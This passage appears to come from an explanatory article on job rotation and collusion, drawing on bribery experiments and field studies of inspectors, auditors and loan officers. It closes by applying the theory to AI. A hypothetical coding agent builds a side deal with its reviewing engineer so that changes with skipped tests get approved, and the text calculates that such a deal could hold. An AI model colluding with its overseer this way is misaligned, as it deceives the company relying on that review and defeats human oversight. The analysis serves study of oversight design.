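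Each newcomer only needs to see what happens to the senior during the newcomer's first year. If anyone breaks the deal, the worker stops giving the favour and the juniors stop hiding faults. The deal holds even on the senior's last day, because by then the senior only has to collect the favour.

The principal can break this chain by replacing both engineers at once, but then the new pair would have nobody to teach them the job. The experimental evidence for the theory is weak. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared groups that replaced one member at a time with groups that replaced both together. Newcomers who joined one at a time responded to what had happened before they arrived, but not enough to raise cooperation substantially.

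### What rotation can cost

So far the supervisor and the agent have used their relationship only to deceive the principal. In many jobs they also rely on it to get useful work done, and rotation then weakens the relationship for both purposes. *Relational incentive contracts with collusion* (Troya-Martinez and Wren-Lewis, 2017) shows that this can reduce corruption while making the work either better or worse.

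In their model, a manager buys from a supplier on the owner's behalf. No contract can specify the quality of the goods, so the manager promises to pay more when it is good. The manager receives a share of the profits and so bears only part of that price. The supplier can also pay the manager kickbacks.

The kickbacks can help the owner because they make the manager's promise to pay for good quality believable. A manager who breaks the promise loses future kickbacks, so the supplier has a reason to work hard. But if the relationship is secure enough, the two can gain more by having the manager pay the top price even for bad goods and the supplier return part of it. The supplier then has less to gain from good quality and makes less effort.

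In the 2021 version of their paper, Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis illustrate this with an example in which the manager bears 67 per cent of the price. The table gives the chance of good quality at four points in that example, calculated from their equations. For comparison, it shows what the owner would get by dealing with the supplier directly.

| Continuation factor | Owner deals with the supplier | Manager can take kickbacks |
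|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 23% | 38% |
| 0.65 | 49% | 47% |
| 0.70 | 71% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 79% | 53% |

If the manager and supplier have a continuation factor of 0.70, rotation that lowers it to 0.65 raises the chance of good quality from 30 to 47 per cent, but lowering it further to 0.60 reduces the chance to 38 per cent. Lowering the factor from 0.75 to 0.70 would also make good quality less likely. The pattern depends on the numbers chosen, and the owner also cares about price, but the example shows why more rotation isn't always better, even when it reliably reduces collusion.

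The case of Aéropostale, the clothing retailer whose manager Christopher Finazzo took kickbacks from South Bay, has elements of both effects. South Bay's late deliveries cost the retailer about $1.8 million in lost sales, yet Finazzo refused to ask for a discount. But South Bay also stored stock, which its contract didn't require, so that the retailer could start printing new styles quickly. In 2017 an appeals court ordered a new calculation of what Finazzo and South Bay owed, because the retailer might not have lost money overall.

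Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis also quote Vanhonacker's advice to Western companies in China, where business often depends on personal ties known as guanxi. Vanhonacker thought it naive to assume that more guanxi among sales and purchasing staff was always better, and recommended rotating them when their ties became too strong. This is sensible if a company can tell when that has happened, which in the example above means distinguishing a continuation factor of 0.70 from one of 0.65.

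The owner may be able to avoid the problem without rotating anyone. In the model, the owner can cap the price the manager may approve and adjust the manager's share of the profits, so that overpaying for bad goods no longer benefits the manager and supplier. This too has a drawback, because a manager with less freedom to reward good work will get less of it. The owner does better to deal with the supplier directly if promises are easy to keep, but if they are hard to keep, the owner may get better quality by employing a manager who takes kickbacks.

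## What have laboratory experiments on rotation found?

In most laboratory experiments on rotation, officials grant favours in return for bribes less often when they are repeatedly paired with new people. The effect on how often people offer bribes is less consistent. Experimenters can observe every bribe, while governments know only about those that are discovered. Governments also tend to introduce rotation after a scandal, when officials have other reasons to be careful, which makes its effect harder to isolate outside the laboratory.

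Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the policy soon after the German government had ordered regular rotation in sensitive offices. He knew of no earlier study and had some reason to doubt that rotation would work. Bribery had influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, even though a city and the committee members it bribed had no further dealings after the vote. Experiments on contributions to a common fund were inconclusive, since some found that fixed groups cooperated more than changing ones, but Andreoni (1988) found the opposite.

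### The bribery game

Abbink used a game from *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999). One player is a firm that wants a favourable decision, and the other is a public official who can grant it. The firm corresponds to the agent in a side deal and the official to the supervisor. The instructions called them player 1 and player 2 and didn't mention bribery.

In each round, the firm can offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers even if the official refuses it. If she accepts, the firm pays and she receives three times the amount, because the same sum is worth more to an official than to a company. She then chooses between an honest decision, which gives each of them 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which gives the firm 56 and her 30. A manipulated decision also takes 3 talers from each of the 16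 other people in the session.

If the firm pays 6 talers and the official manipulates the decision, each ends the round with 48 talers, 12 more than without the deal. The pair gains 24 talers in total, and everyone else loses 48.

Each accepted bribe also carries a 0.3 per cent chance of disqualification, in which case both players lose everything they have earned and cannot play again. A pair that exchanges a bribe in all 30 rounds has an 8.6 per cent chance of being disqualified. Since people earned roughly 1,000 talers over the whole game, the risk costs each player about 3 talers per bribe on average.

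In a single round, a selfish official will take the bribe and still decide honestly, because she already has the money and manipulating the decision would cost her 6 talers. The firm expects this, so it offers nothing. In theory, repeating the game for thirty rounds makes no difference, because everyone knows which round is the last.

If the number of rounds were not fixed in advance, the deal could hold. The official would give up 6 talers each time to protect future bribes worth 18 to her. By the earlier condition, a continuation factor of one third would be enough, ignoring the risk of disqualification.

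Abbink and colleagues first had people play all 30 rounds with the same partner, and many exchanged bribes for favours. The harm to other participants did not appear to affect the partners' behaviour. The risk of disqualification significantly reduced bribery, even though people typically underestimated that risk.

### What happened when partners changed

Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs from that study with 54 new participants whom the computer re-matched at random every round. The rules were otherwise the same.

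| | Same partner throughout | Random partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, counting no offer as zero | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Share of decisions that officials manipulated | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| How much more firms offered after a manipulated decision than after an honest one | 3.43 talers | 1.20 talers |
| Average earnings per person per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

Offers fell by 44 per cent and manipulated decisions by 67 per cent. The first result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level and the second at the 1 per cent level, both in one-sided tests, which look only for a reduction. The 54 participants counted as only nine independent groups, because people who kept meeting one another influenced each other's choices.

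Manipulated decisions fell more than offers because officials were also less likely to do what the firm had paid for. They refused bribes about as often as before, so more of them must have kept the money and decided honestly. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall decline, since firms also offered less. When Abbink looked at small and large bribes separately, officials did what the firm had paid for less often in both cases, but neither difference was significant at the 5 per cent level.

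The third row of the table suggests that officials changed their behaviour because manipulating a decision brought them larger offers later. With a fixed partner, the firm's next offer was 3.43 talers higher after a manipulated decision than after an honest one. After tripling, that was worth about 10 talers to the official, more than the 6 she had given up. With changing partners, the difference was worth only 3.6 talers, and usually another official received it. Some of the gap may come from firms that were already on good terms with their official, but it fits the theory that people repay a bribe partly to get the next one.

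### Why did anyone still bribe a stranger?

Officials with changing partners still manipulated one decision in seven. Few of these can have been mistakes, because officials rarely manipulated a decision when the firm had offered nothing.

The chance of meeting the same firm again doesn't explain much either. Without telling the participants, Abbink had divided each session into groups of three firms and three officials, so an official had a one-in-three chance of meeting the same firm in the next round. Even if she had known this, a manipulated decision would have cost her 6 talers and brought her only about 1.2 talers in higher offers in that next round.

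The most likely explanation is that some people feel they should return a favour. Tirole had suspected that honour and social custom mattered mainly in brief encounters, and this result gives his view some support. But these officials were not kind to people in general, since they took money from 16 others to repay one stranger.

Firms had little to gain by relying on such officials. They made an offer in about a third of the rounds, and the average offer was about 5 talers. Even if every manipulated decision followed an offer, only about 43 per cent of offers would have succeeded, so an offer was worth at most 8.6 talers on average. An accepted offer cost about 10 talers, including the fee and the risk of disqualification. Refused offers cost less, so the firms may have come close to breaking even.

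An official who reciprocates a bribe can also encourage the firm to try bribing her successor. Nine of the 27 firms never received a manipulated decision, so Abbink could compare offers after manipulated and honest decisions only for the other 18. Of those, 16 offered more after a manipulated decision, even though they would probably face a different official next.

### Do other experiments agree?

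Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, compared fixed and changing partners in both countries. With changing partners, Chinese and German officials more often took the bribe and gave nothing in return. German firms seemed to anticipate this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. The effect on Chinese firms' offers was not statistically significant.

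This doesn't show that the two countries differ, because an effect of the same true size in both can be significant in one sample and not in the other. Bühren discusses norms of trust and reciprocity as a possible explanation.

Chinese students don't appear to bribe more than German students in long relationships. In Hennig-Schmidt and Geng's *Sensitivity to Corruption* (2014), they played the Bonn game with fixed partners and the same kind of neutral instructions. The average offer was 2.51 talers and officials manipulated 41 per cent of decisions, close to the German figures. If rotation does affect Chinese firms less, the reason may be what they expect from strangers.

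Pairs also varied widely around these averages. In six of the 18 Chinese pairs, the official manipulated at most 13 per cent of decisions, while in ten pairs she manipulated at least half. All the pairs faced the same payoffs, so whether a pair colludes seems to depend heavily on the two people and how they start.

#### Officials who can't cheat the briber

In Abbink's game, a firm may pay a bribe and get nothing in return. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) instead studied officials who had committed to reciprocating any bribe they accepted. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions as a result.

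The steady offers make sense because rotation no longer increased the risk of paying for nothing. The refusals are harder to explain, because once an official has to return a bribe, the exchange no longer depends on a future relationship, and a bribe from a stranger is worth as much to her as one from anyone else.

Another puzzle is that firms kept making offers that officials rarely accepted. Fisar and colleagues found this consistent with a quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and make them more often when they lose less by them. In the Bonn game, for example, a refused offer cost a firm only 2 talers, so a firm could afford to make many offers.

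#### A contradictory result

The 2014 Czech experiment *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* modified the game from Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), the journal version of the Bonn study. There was less bribery without rotation than with it, and the number of rounds between rotations made no difference. This is the only one of these experiments that varied how often partners changed, which a real organisation has to decide.

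The changes to the game may have caused the contradiction, but the result also fits a pattern in which rotation affects officials' behaviour more consistently than it affects bribe offers. Rotation reduced offers in Bonn and among Bühren's German firms, but not clearly among his Chinese firms, and not at all when officials had committed themselves to returning bribes. Officials' behaviour changed in the expected direction in all of these cases, so an organisation that judged rotation by the number of attempted bribes might miss part of its benefit.

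#### What firms expect

Offers may respond less reliably because firms act on beliefs about officials that can be wrong. ECONtribute's *Biases About Bribery in Certain Countries Facilitate Corruption* describes an experiment in which participants from 18 nations offered more bribes to officials from countries with a reputation for corruption.

Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues ran a bribery game with 2,506 people in nine countries for *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*. In one version, a monitor could pay to report a bribe, which gave the briber a 50 per cent chance of a fine. A selfish monitor would never pay to report, yet participants offered significantly fewer bribes when there was a monitor. American monitors reported most often, although participants had expected German monitors to do so.

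If rotation works in the same way, it should deter more bribes when firms expect new officials to be unhelpful. A firm that thinks all officials are corrupt will keep offering bribes until enough officials have failed to help it.

Adding a second official may be worse than replacing the first. Many organisations require two people to approve a decision, expecting each to keep the other honest. In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) found that groups in China and Germany were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering and when receiving bribes.

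### Can rotation break up people who already favour each other?

Abbink's re-matched players were strangers from the start, so his experiment shows how rotation prevents relationships from forming. Real organisations usually introduce rotation among people who have known each other for years. In *Give and You Shall Receive*, Murray, Frijters and Vorster (2015) tested how rotation affects existing relationships, using 160 students in Brisbane.

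Their game involves mutual favouritism and no bribes. In each round, one member of a group of four chooses another to receive a bonus of 25 units. The three candidates have productivities of 1, 2 and 3 in that round, and everyone in the group earns the chosen person's productivity. Whoever gets the bonus makes the next choice.

Choosing the least productive candidate instead of the most productive costs each of the four players 2 units. But two players who always choose each other, which the researchers called an alliance, receive the bonus every other round, about twice as often as they would if everyone chose on merit.

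After 25 rounds, some groups switched to rotation for another 25. The person with the bonus now had only a 50 per cent chance of choosing next, and each of the others had a one-in-six chance. Before the game, players in some groups had also read a story saying that a particular player was a friend who had helped them.

| | Strangers, before | Strangers, with rotation | "Friends", before | "Friends", with rotation |
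|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in an alliance | 26% | 11% | 70% | 43% |
| Average length of an alliance, in rounds | 6.2 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Alliances per group | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Choices on merit | 60% | 62% | 47% | 42% |

Rotation reduced the time that groups spent in alliances, but it did not significantly change how often people chose on merit. The two results differ partly because Murray and colleagues counted an alliance as over as soon as someone outside the pair received the bonus. Under rotation, there was a one-in-three chance each round that an outsider would choose next, so many alliances were counted as over while the two partners were still loyal to each other.

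This is clearest in the groups of "friends", which often contained two pairs. Rotation passed control back and forth between the pairs. In one group, two players remained allies for most of the rotation rounds, and when the other two got to choose, they sometimes chose each other.

Under rotation, participants would have earned more if everyone had stopped the favouritism at once. The researchers calculated that, without rotation, the first person to choose would earn about 350 units over 25 rounds in a group where everyone tries to form alliances, compared with 227 in a group that chooses on merit. Rotation lowers the 350 to 214, so merit becomes the better arrangement. But a person who chooses on merit while the others seek alliances earns only about 160, so nobody wants to switch first, and old alliances survive although they now earn less than a group choosing on merit would.

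Other groups kept the original turn-taking but had a bonus of 3 units instead of 25, which is like reducing the stake in a side deal. Choices on merit rose from 47 to 57 per cent among "friends" and fell from 60 to 56 per cent among strangers. Neither change was significant on its own, but the difference between the two kinds of group was. Murray and colleagues suggest that people with secure friendships can agree to stop favouring each other without fearing revenge.

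These comparisons are rough. The "before" figures cover all the groups, not just those that later had rotation, and only six groups of "friends" went through rotation. No group played all 50 rounds under the original rules, so some of the changes may reflect practice or boredom.

### How different is a real office?

The sums were small. In Bonn, a participant playing an official gave up the equivalent of about 9 euro cents by manipulating a decision, and a bribe of 6 talers was worth about 28 cents to her. People who return such a small favour out of politeness may still keep a large bribe without helping. The penalty was also small, since disqualified participants lost only an afternoon's earnings, while a real official could lose a career.

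Most of the participants were students, who may bribe more readily than the people who run offices. Auer, Berg and Hoffmann (2025), in *Inter- and intragenerational differences in corrupt behavior*, had 168 Germans play a bribery game online and found that younger people were more inclined to bribe than older ones. In the Brisbane experiment, men and business students were more likely to form alliances. The amount of bribery in a student experiment is a poor guide to the amount in a ministry, though neither finding shows whether rotation would work better or worse on older officials.

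Neutral instructions may also have made bribery easier. When Hennig-Schmidt and Geng described the same game openly as bribery, Chinese officials accepted 59 per cent of offers instead of 78 per cent. They manipulated 21 per cent of decisions instead of 41 per cent, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Firms' offers did not change significantly. The 2014 Czech experiment also described its game in two ways and found no significant difference.

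Anonymity in Abbink's experiment probably made rotation more effective than it would be in practice. Participants playing firms couldn't recognise an official they had met before, ask a colleague about her or offer her a job, and they learned nothing about what other pairs were doing. When a real firm's friendly official is rotated away, the firm can still telephone her, and she can introduce it to her successor.

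The largest difference is how often partners changed. Abbink's participants got a new partner after every decision, about every two minutes, which he described as an idealised version of rotation. In his game, a deal with no known end can last if the pair has at least a one-in-three chance of meeting again. An official who leaves at random after two decisions on average has a one-in-two chance of meeting the firm again, which is enough. A ministry that moves its officials every few years, after hundreds of decisions, can't expect the two-thirds reduction that Abbink found.

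## What do the records of real inspectors, auditors and loan officers show?

Supervisors in real organisations are often more lenient towards people they have dealt with before, but a side deal is only one possible reason. The clearest evidence of side deals comes from a port in Madagascar, where customs brokers seem to have paid to get the same inspectors repeatedly.

Suppose the engineer found five faults in the worker's first sample and reports only two in the twentieth. The engineer may be leaving out faults in return for favours from the worker. But the engineer may also have grown complacent and stopped looking closely, or may like the worker and give them the benefit of the doubt. Or the worker may have fixed the problems the engineer pointed out, in which case the report is accurate.

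Rotation could help in the first three cases, because a new engineer has no deal with the worker, checks the work afresh and isn't yet a friend. If the worker has really improved, the owner loses an engineer who knows the machines and gains nothing. A researcher needs more than the reports to tell these cases apart. It helps to know how many faults there really were, whether the engineer is most lenient when the worker has most to gain, and what happens when the two are about to stop working together.

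### Inspectors who come back

Jin and Lee (2018) found in *A Tale of Repetition* that a new restaurant inspector in Florida reports 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit, even after allowing for some inspectors being stricter than others. Real improvement can't easily explain the gap, because a new inspector should find fewer violations in a cleaner restaurant.

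Jin and Lee think inspectors probably pay more attention on a first visit. The timing supports this explanation, since the gap already exists by the previous inspector's second visit, which leaves little time for a friendship or a deal to develop. But violation counts can't rule out either one.

Multinational companies also hire auditing firms to check that their suppliers' factories follow rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large firm carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Audit teams reported 4 per cent fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before. The average audit found 6.5 violations, so this is a drop to about 6.2.

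Factory improvement could also explain why returning auditors record fewer violations, because a returning auditor can never appear at a factory's first audit. Compared with the first audit, factories had about 0.9 fewer violations at the second, 2.2 fewer at the third and 2.8 fewer at the fourth. Without accounting for this trend, much of the decline would look like leniency. Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself and allowed for the number of previous audits, and the 4 per cent difference remained. The auditing firm also told them that it chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so auditors don't seem to have picked the factories they liked.

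The study can't distinguish between the other three explanations. Auditors who know a factory may look again for the problems they found last time and miss new ones. They may also come to see things as the managers do, or the managers may feel safe enough to offer them a bribe.

An average fall as small as 4 per cent could arise in at least two ways. Every returning team might overlook a little, or one in 25 might report nothing at all while the rest are as strict as newcomers. The second pattern would look much more like a few side deals.

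Who paid mattered more. Audit teams reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

### Auditors whom the plant can't choose

Researchers can tell whether an agent has improved by taking their own measurements. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent technicians from engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the ordinary system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit.

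Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low readings. Merely careless auditors would have made mistakes in both directions. Some auditors seem not to have taken measurements at all. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

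The ordinary system already included a form of rotation. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the pollution board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Neither rule prevented widespread falsification. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect work from other plants. Ending one relationship therefore takes away little of what the auditor earns by being lenient.

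The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. At about half of the plants, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technicians rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

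Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants then cut their emissions, presumably because they expected the pollution board to learn about violations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen them. The false reports therefore didn't come from a lack of skill, or from a few dishonest firms that the new system excluded. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the improvement either. The new system paid auditors only 21,000 rupees more per plant, while the researchers estimate that taking proper measurements cost about 26,000 more than skipping them.

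Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes, so the experiment can't show the effect of random assignment alone. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor could still take the plant's money if nobody checked the readings. Checking the readings would do little if lenient auditors still attracted more clients.

The results are better evidence about the agent's power over the supervisor's income than about rotation. The auditors in Gujarat, like Acemoglu's auditor, had a client to please, and the reform took away the client's power to choose and pay them. The Gujarat case also shows that limiting a supervisor's tenure may achieve little while the agent keeps that power.

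### Loan officers who expect to hand over an account

Rotation can make supervisors more honest even before it happens. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studies a large multinational bank in Argentina that recommended a loan officer manage a company's account for no more than three years. Each month, the officer rated the company's risk from 1 (safest) to 5. The researchers could compare these ratings with those of other banks and with what the borrowers later did.

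During the first two years of a relationship, the ratings became more optimistic and less informative. At the end of the second year, companies with a rating of 2 were no more likely to default than companies with a rating of 1, after allowing for other banks' opinions. At the end of the third year, when rotation was close, the difference was 28 percentage points. Either the officers had known more than they reported, or they could find out more when they had a reason to.

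Changes in the borrowers can't explain this, because the comparison takes into account the monthly ratings that other banks gave the same companies. Ratings from the bank's computer program, which used only hard information such as accounts and repayment history, didn't follow the same pattern. The officers' ratings improved even when the bank left an officer in charge of the account after the third year, so the expectation of rotation was enough to improve the ratings.

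A side deal is harder to rule out because it could produce similar timing. An officer about to lose an account can expect few further favours from the borrower, so the officer has less reason to hide bad news.

But Hertzberg and colleagues found a more convincing explanation in the officers' careers. Officers who downgraded a company in their third year of managing it later managed 15 per cent fewer companies, because the bad news reflected on their own work. Those who downgraded a company in their first six months suffered no such harm, since they could hardly be responsible for its problems. If a successor exposed the bad news, the damage to the previous officer's career was two to four times as large as if that officer had reported it. So officers had a reason to withhold bad news until just before someone else would report it.

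Two further results fit this account. Rotation didn't affect the ratings of the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were probably well established. It is hard to see why favours from borrowers would stop influencing older officers. The pattern was also stronger among officers who had arranged more loans and so had more of their own decisions to defend.

This kind of leniency needs no cooperation from the borrower. The officer is partly reporting on her own performance, so she hides bad news to protect herself. Rotation helps because her successor has no such reason to hide it. So if reports become more accurate before a handover, the principal can't conclude that rotation has broken up a side deal.

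The newcomers don't seem to have exaggerated problems to look sharp, since their ratings predicted defaults about as well as those of the officers they replaced.

### Brokers who met the same inspector too often

The study from Madagascar comes closest to identifying side deals. At the port of Toamasina, about 16 customs inspectors check goods that some 46 brokers declare on behalf of importers. A broker who understates the value of the goods lowers the importer's tax. A computer is supposed to assign each new declaration to the inspector on duty with the fewest waiting, so that brokers can't predict who will get it.

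In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) used the records to find pairs of inspectors and brokers that met more often than this rule would produce. A typical broker files 173 declarations in half a year. If 16 inspectors worked equally fast, each would handle about 11. One inspector might get 15 by luck, but not 40. After allowing for differences in speed, Chalendard and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of declarations came from pairs that met more often than chance could plausibly explain.

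They also looked at imports on which no tax was due or that needed no inspection, for which a broker had little reason to want a particular inspector. Suspicious pairs accounted for none of the declarations where no tax was due and 1 per cent of those where no inspection was needed.

The suspicious pairs' declarations deserved closer attention because they had higher tax rates and risk scores, and their declared prices were further below the usual price for such goods. Yet the inspectors examined them less closely. If an inspector's share of a broker's declarations was 10 percentage points higher than expected, she cleared them about 20 per cent faster and was 2.8 percentage points less likely to report fraud. That is a large difference, since inspectors reported fraud in only 8 per cent of all declarations.

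#### Could it have been familiarity?

An inspector might work faster with a broker she knows and has learned to trust. To test this, Chalendard and colleagues measured familiarity by counting how many of the broker's declarations the inspector had cleared in the previous six months. They could separate familiarity from suspicious pairing because a large broker meets every inspector often without meeting any of them suspiciously often. Controlling for familiarity hardly changed the results. Familiarity also can't explain why the riskiest declarations went to the inspectors whom the brokers met suspiciously often.

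The results also held when the researchers accounted for busy periods, left out declarations filed at night or at weekends, and excluded the three inspectors with the largest share of suspicious declarations. They found no sign that brokers were simply choosing inspectors who knew little about certain goods.

The most direct test of whether familiarity makes inspectors lenient became possible when an outside company took over assigning them to brokers. Some pairs still met unusually often by chance, but the inspectors were no more lenient towards those brokers. This is good evidence against familiarity as the explanation, although such pairs were rare.

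An outside auditor noticed that someone was using the computer system's administrator account several times a day, when most customs offices need it a few times a year. The auditor also saw long queues outside the office of the head of the IT department, which doesn't normally deal with the public. The port manager admitted that people were manipulating the inspector assignments. Although nobody observed a bribe, Chalendard and colleagues concluded that brokers were probably bribing IT staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted, and then sharing the tax savings with her.

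#### Why did the brokers need to choose?

If the random draw had been honest, the same broker and inspector would still have met about 11 times in half a year. In theory, that is often enough for patient people to sustain a side deal. But an honest draw does stop the broker from deciding who checks a particularly valuable shipment.

Choosing the inspector mattered because some inspectors were more willing to collude than others. A broker who could choose could agree on terms before the goods arrived, and the inspector could clear them before anyone noticed the low price. Honest inspectors noticed that something was wrong. One said that in seven months they had never handled a declaration from certain brokers, and another complained of never getting "the good declarations".

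Chalendard and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses deals between brokers and inspectors who met by chance. If every inspector had been equally corrupt, brokers would have had no reason to choose among them, and the records would have looked random.

Newly arrived inspectors handled a smaller share of suspicious declarations than established inspectors did. This fits the idea that side deals take time to develop, but perhaps brokers hadn't yet found out which newcomers would cooperate.

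#### Rewards that were too small

The government already rewarded inspectors for finding fraud. They earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's average income per person, and received 5 to 20 per cent of any fine they imposed.

The rewards for honest inspectors seem to have been too small compared with the tax at stake. Without the collusion, the average suspicious declaration would have brought in another $2,962 in tax. If the fine merely equalled that amount, an honest inspector would earn a bonus of at most $592, and the broker could easily offer her more. She also had little reason to fear punishment, since only 6 per cent of inspectors in a national survey said that unethical behaviour led to it.

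The losses came to about 3 per cent of the tax collected at the port, and the two worst inspectors in each half-year accounted for 55 per cent of the losses. Yet the inspectors most involved in the scheme collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because they had arranged to receive the most valuable shipments. A customs director who judged inspectors by revenue might have rated them the best in the port.

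### How the IT staff got around the random draw

Random assignment only works if nobody can control which cases are assigned at random. After seeing the early results, the head of Madagascar's customs service punished several inspectors and suspended the head of the IT department. In November 2017, the service handed the assignment of declarations to GasyNet, an outside company that chose inspectors at random with its own software. The suspicious pairings then almost disappeared.

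They returned about four months later. GasyNet received an automatic message whenever a broker filed a declaration, and IT staff had worked out how to switch the messages off for a while. A broker in the scheme could file during that time, and GasyNet would not know there was a declaration to assign. In all, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, about 7 per cent, bypassed the draw. Some belonged to honest brokers who happened to file while the messages were off.

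The hidden declarations went disproportionately to the inspectors whom the same brokers had favoured before the reform. The deals had evidently survived several months in which the partners couldn't choose each other. Relative to the usual price, the prices on the hidden declarations were also about 20 per cent lower than those on declarations in the draw. Inspectors treated a hidden declaration leniently only when it came from a broker whom they met too often. Chalendard and colleagues estimated that these particular declarations would have brought in more than twice as much tax without the collusion.

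GasyNet could identify the missing declarations by comparing those it had assigned with the list of goods that had cleared customs. This check is simple, but the people who run the assignment system may not make it if they have something to hide. Customs eventually stopped the manipulation with better computer systems.

The port manager could also override the computer, officially to cover for absent inspectors. He reassigned about 6 per cent of declarations before the reform, and his changes made the suspicious pairings more common. Random assignment reduces the power of individual supervisors but gives more to whoever controls the assignments, so a broker who can bribe that person can choose the supervisor again.

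The effect on tax revenue is less certain. Revenue per declaration rose in the first months after GasyNet took over, but the increase didn't last. Customs also punished inspectors and suspended the head of IT at about the same time, so the random draw may not explain all of the early gains.

### Supervisors who later work for the agent

Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners showed less favouritism towards future employers when a recession made hiring unlikely. Friendship can't easily explain this, because an examiner who merely liked a firm's lawyers would have had no reason to become stricter in a recession. The finding supports the idea that examiners expected a reward for leniency, but it doesn't show that anyone discussed one.

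The examiners had many chances to see how the firms behaved. De Chiara and Schwarz report that at least six law firms each filed more than 10,000 applications during the 15 years of the study.

Other research suggests that employers also hire supervisors for being good at their jobs. According to De Chiara and Schwarz, Kempf found that the more accurate analysts at Moody's, a credit rating agency, were more likely to join the banks whose securities the agency rated. But analysts who had rated a particular deal unusually generously were also more likely to get a job at one of the banks involved. Employers may therefore reward supervisors for general accuracy and also for leniency toward the employers themselves.

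In Brazil, Barbosa and Straub found that health officials who later joined private suppliers had bought products at lower prices. But officials who had worked for a supplier before taking office bought more from it, and at higher prices. Banning officials from later joining suppliers would not prevent this, and might discourage capable officials.

DeHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms had, if anything, enforced the rules more aggressively, but those who went on to work in Washington tended to be laxer. A supervisor's later job with the other side is therefore weak evidence of a side deal unless the supervisor's earlier decisions also favoured the future employer.

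### When rotation makes the work worse

Rotation can remove a supervisor's reason to work hard if nobody can tell afterwards who made a mistake. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied mandatory rotation of loan officers. They agree with Hertzberg and colleagues that officers behave better if a successor may expose what they have hidden, but say this holds only when the bank has hard information about who did what.

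*Costs of Job Rotation* finds that performance suffers when one loan officer hands a loan to another and the only warning signs are impressions of the borrower's character. If the loan goes bad a few months later, each officer can blame the other, so neither has much reason to look after a loan that both will manage. The bank can blame the first officer if the file contains a missed payment from before the handover.

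This seems to conflict with the results from Argentina, where the officers' ratings relied partly on personal judgement. But those officers had to record their judgement as a number every month, and the bank could later check those numbers against which companies defaulted. A principal may therefore need to keep good records for rotation to work, especially when a supervisor's findings are hard to prove.

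Rotation can also waste experience. In the factory audits, teams with a longer-serving member reported more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before. Short and colleagues estimate that a team whose longest-serving member had five years' experience would report roughly a fifth more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. This is much larger than the 4 per cent difference between returning and new auditors. An auditing firm may therefore find fewer problems if it replaces experienced people with beginners instead of moving them between factories.

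Even rotating auditors costs money. Managers at several auditing firms told Short and colleagues that auditors who already knew a factory could finish sooner, which made the audit cheaper. A buyer might do better to spend the money on training. Teams reported about 0.14 more violations per audit for each extra course their best-trained member had taken, so two extra courses were associated with about as many additional findings as replacing a returning auditor with a newcomer.

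## Do long-running relationships between AI systems and their overseers meet the conditions?

These relationships meet some of the conditions. An AI system with a lasting memory can deal with the same overseer hundreds of times and save that person a lot of work. It is less clear whether the system has any use for future leniency, or whether it would stop helping an overseer who became strict. No published study appears to have observed self-enforcing collusion between an AI system and a human overseer. The closest experiments use AI models as both the agent and the supervisor.

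A company might use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software largely on its own, and have the same engineer review its changes every working day. The agent keeps notes from one day to the next. The company is the principal because it wants sound code and relies on the engineer to confirm that the code is sound. On one day in ten, the engineer notices a problem that should delay a change, such as a skipped test. If she approves the change anyway, the agent avoids the rework. They would have a side deal if she kept approving such changes because the agent made her job easier, and the agent kept making her job easier because she approved them.

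### Will the two meet again?

Suppose the company uses a model for 125 working days on average, or about six months, and might replace it on any day. The chance that the agent and its supervisor are still paired tomorrow is then 99.2 per cent. If the agent values tomorrow as much as today, the earlier formula for occasional findings puts the largest credible payment at about 93 per cent of what a hidden finding is worth to the agent. On this measure, the relationship is secure enough to support almost any favour.

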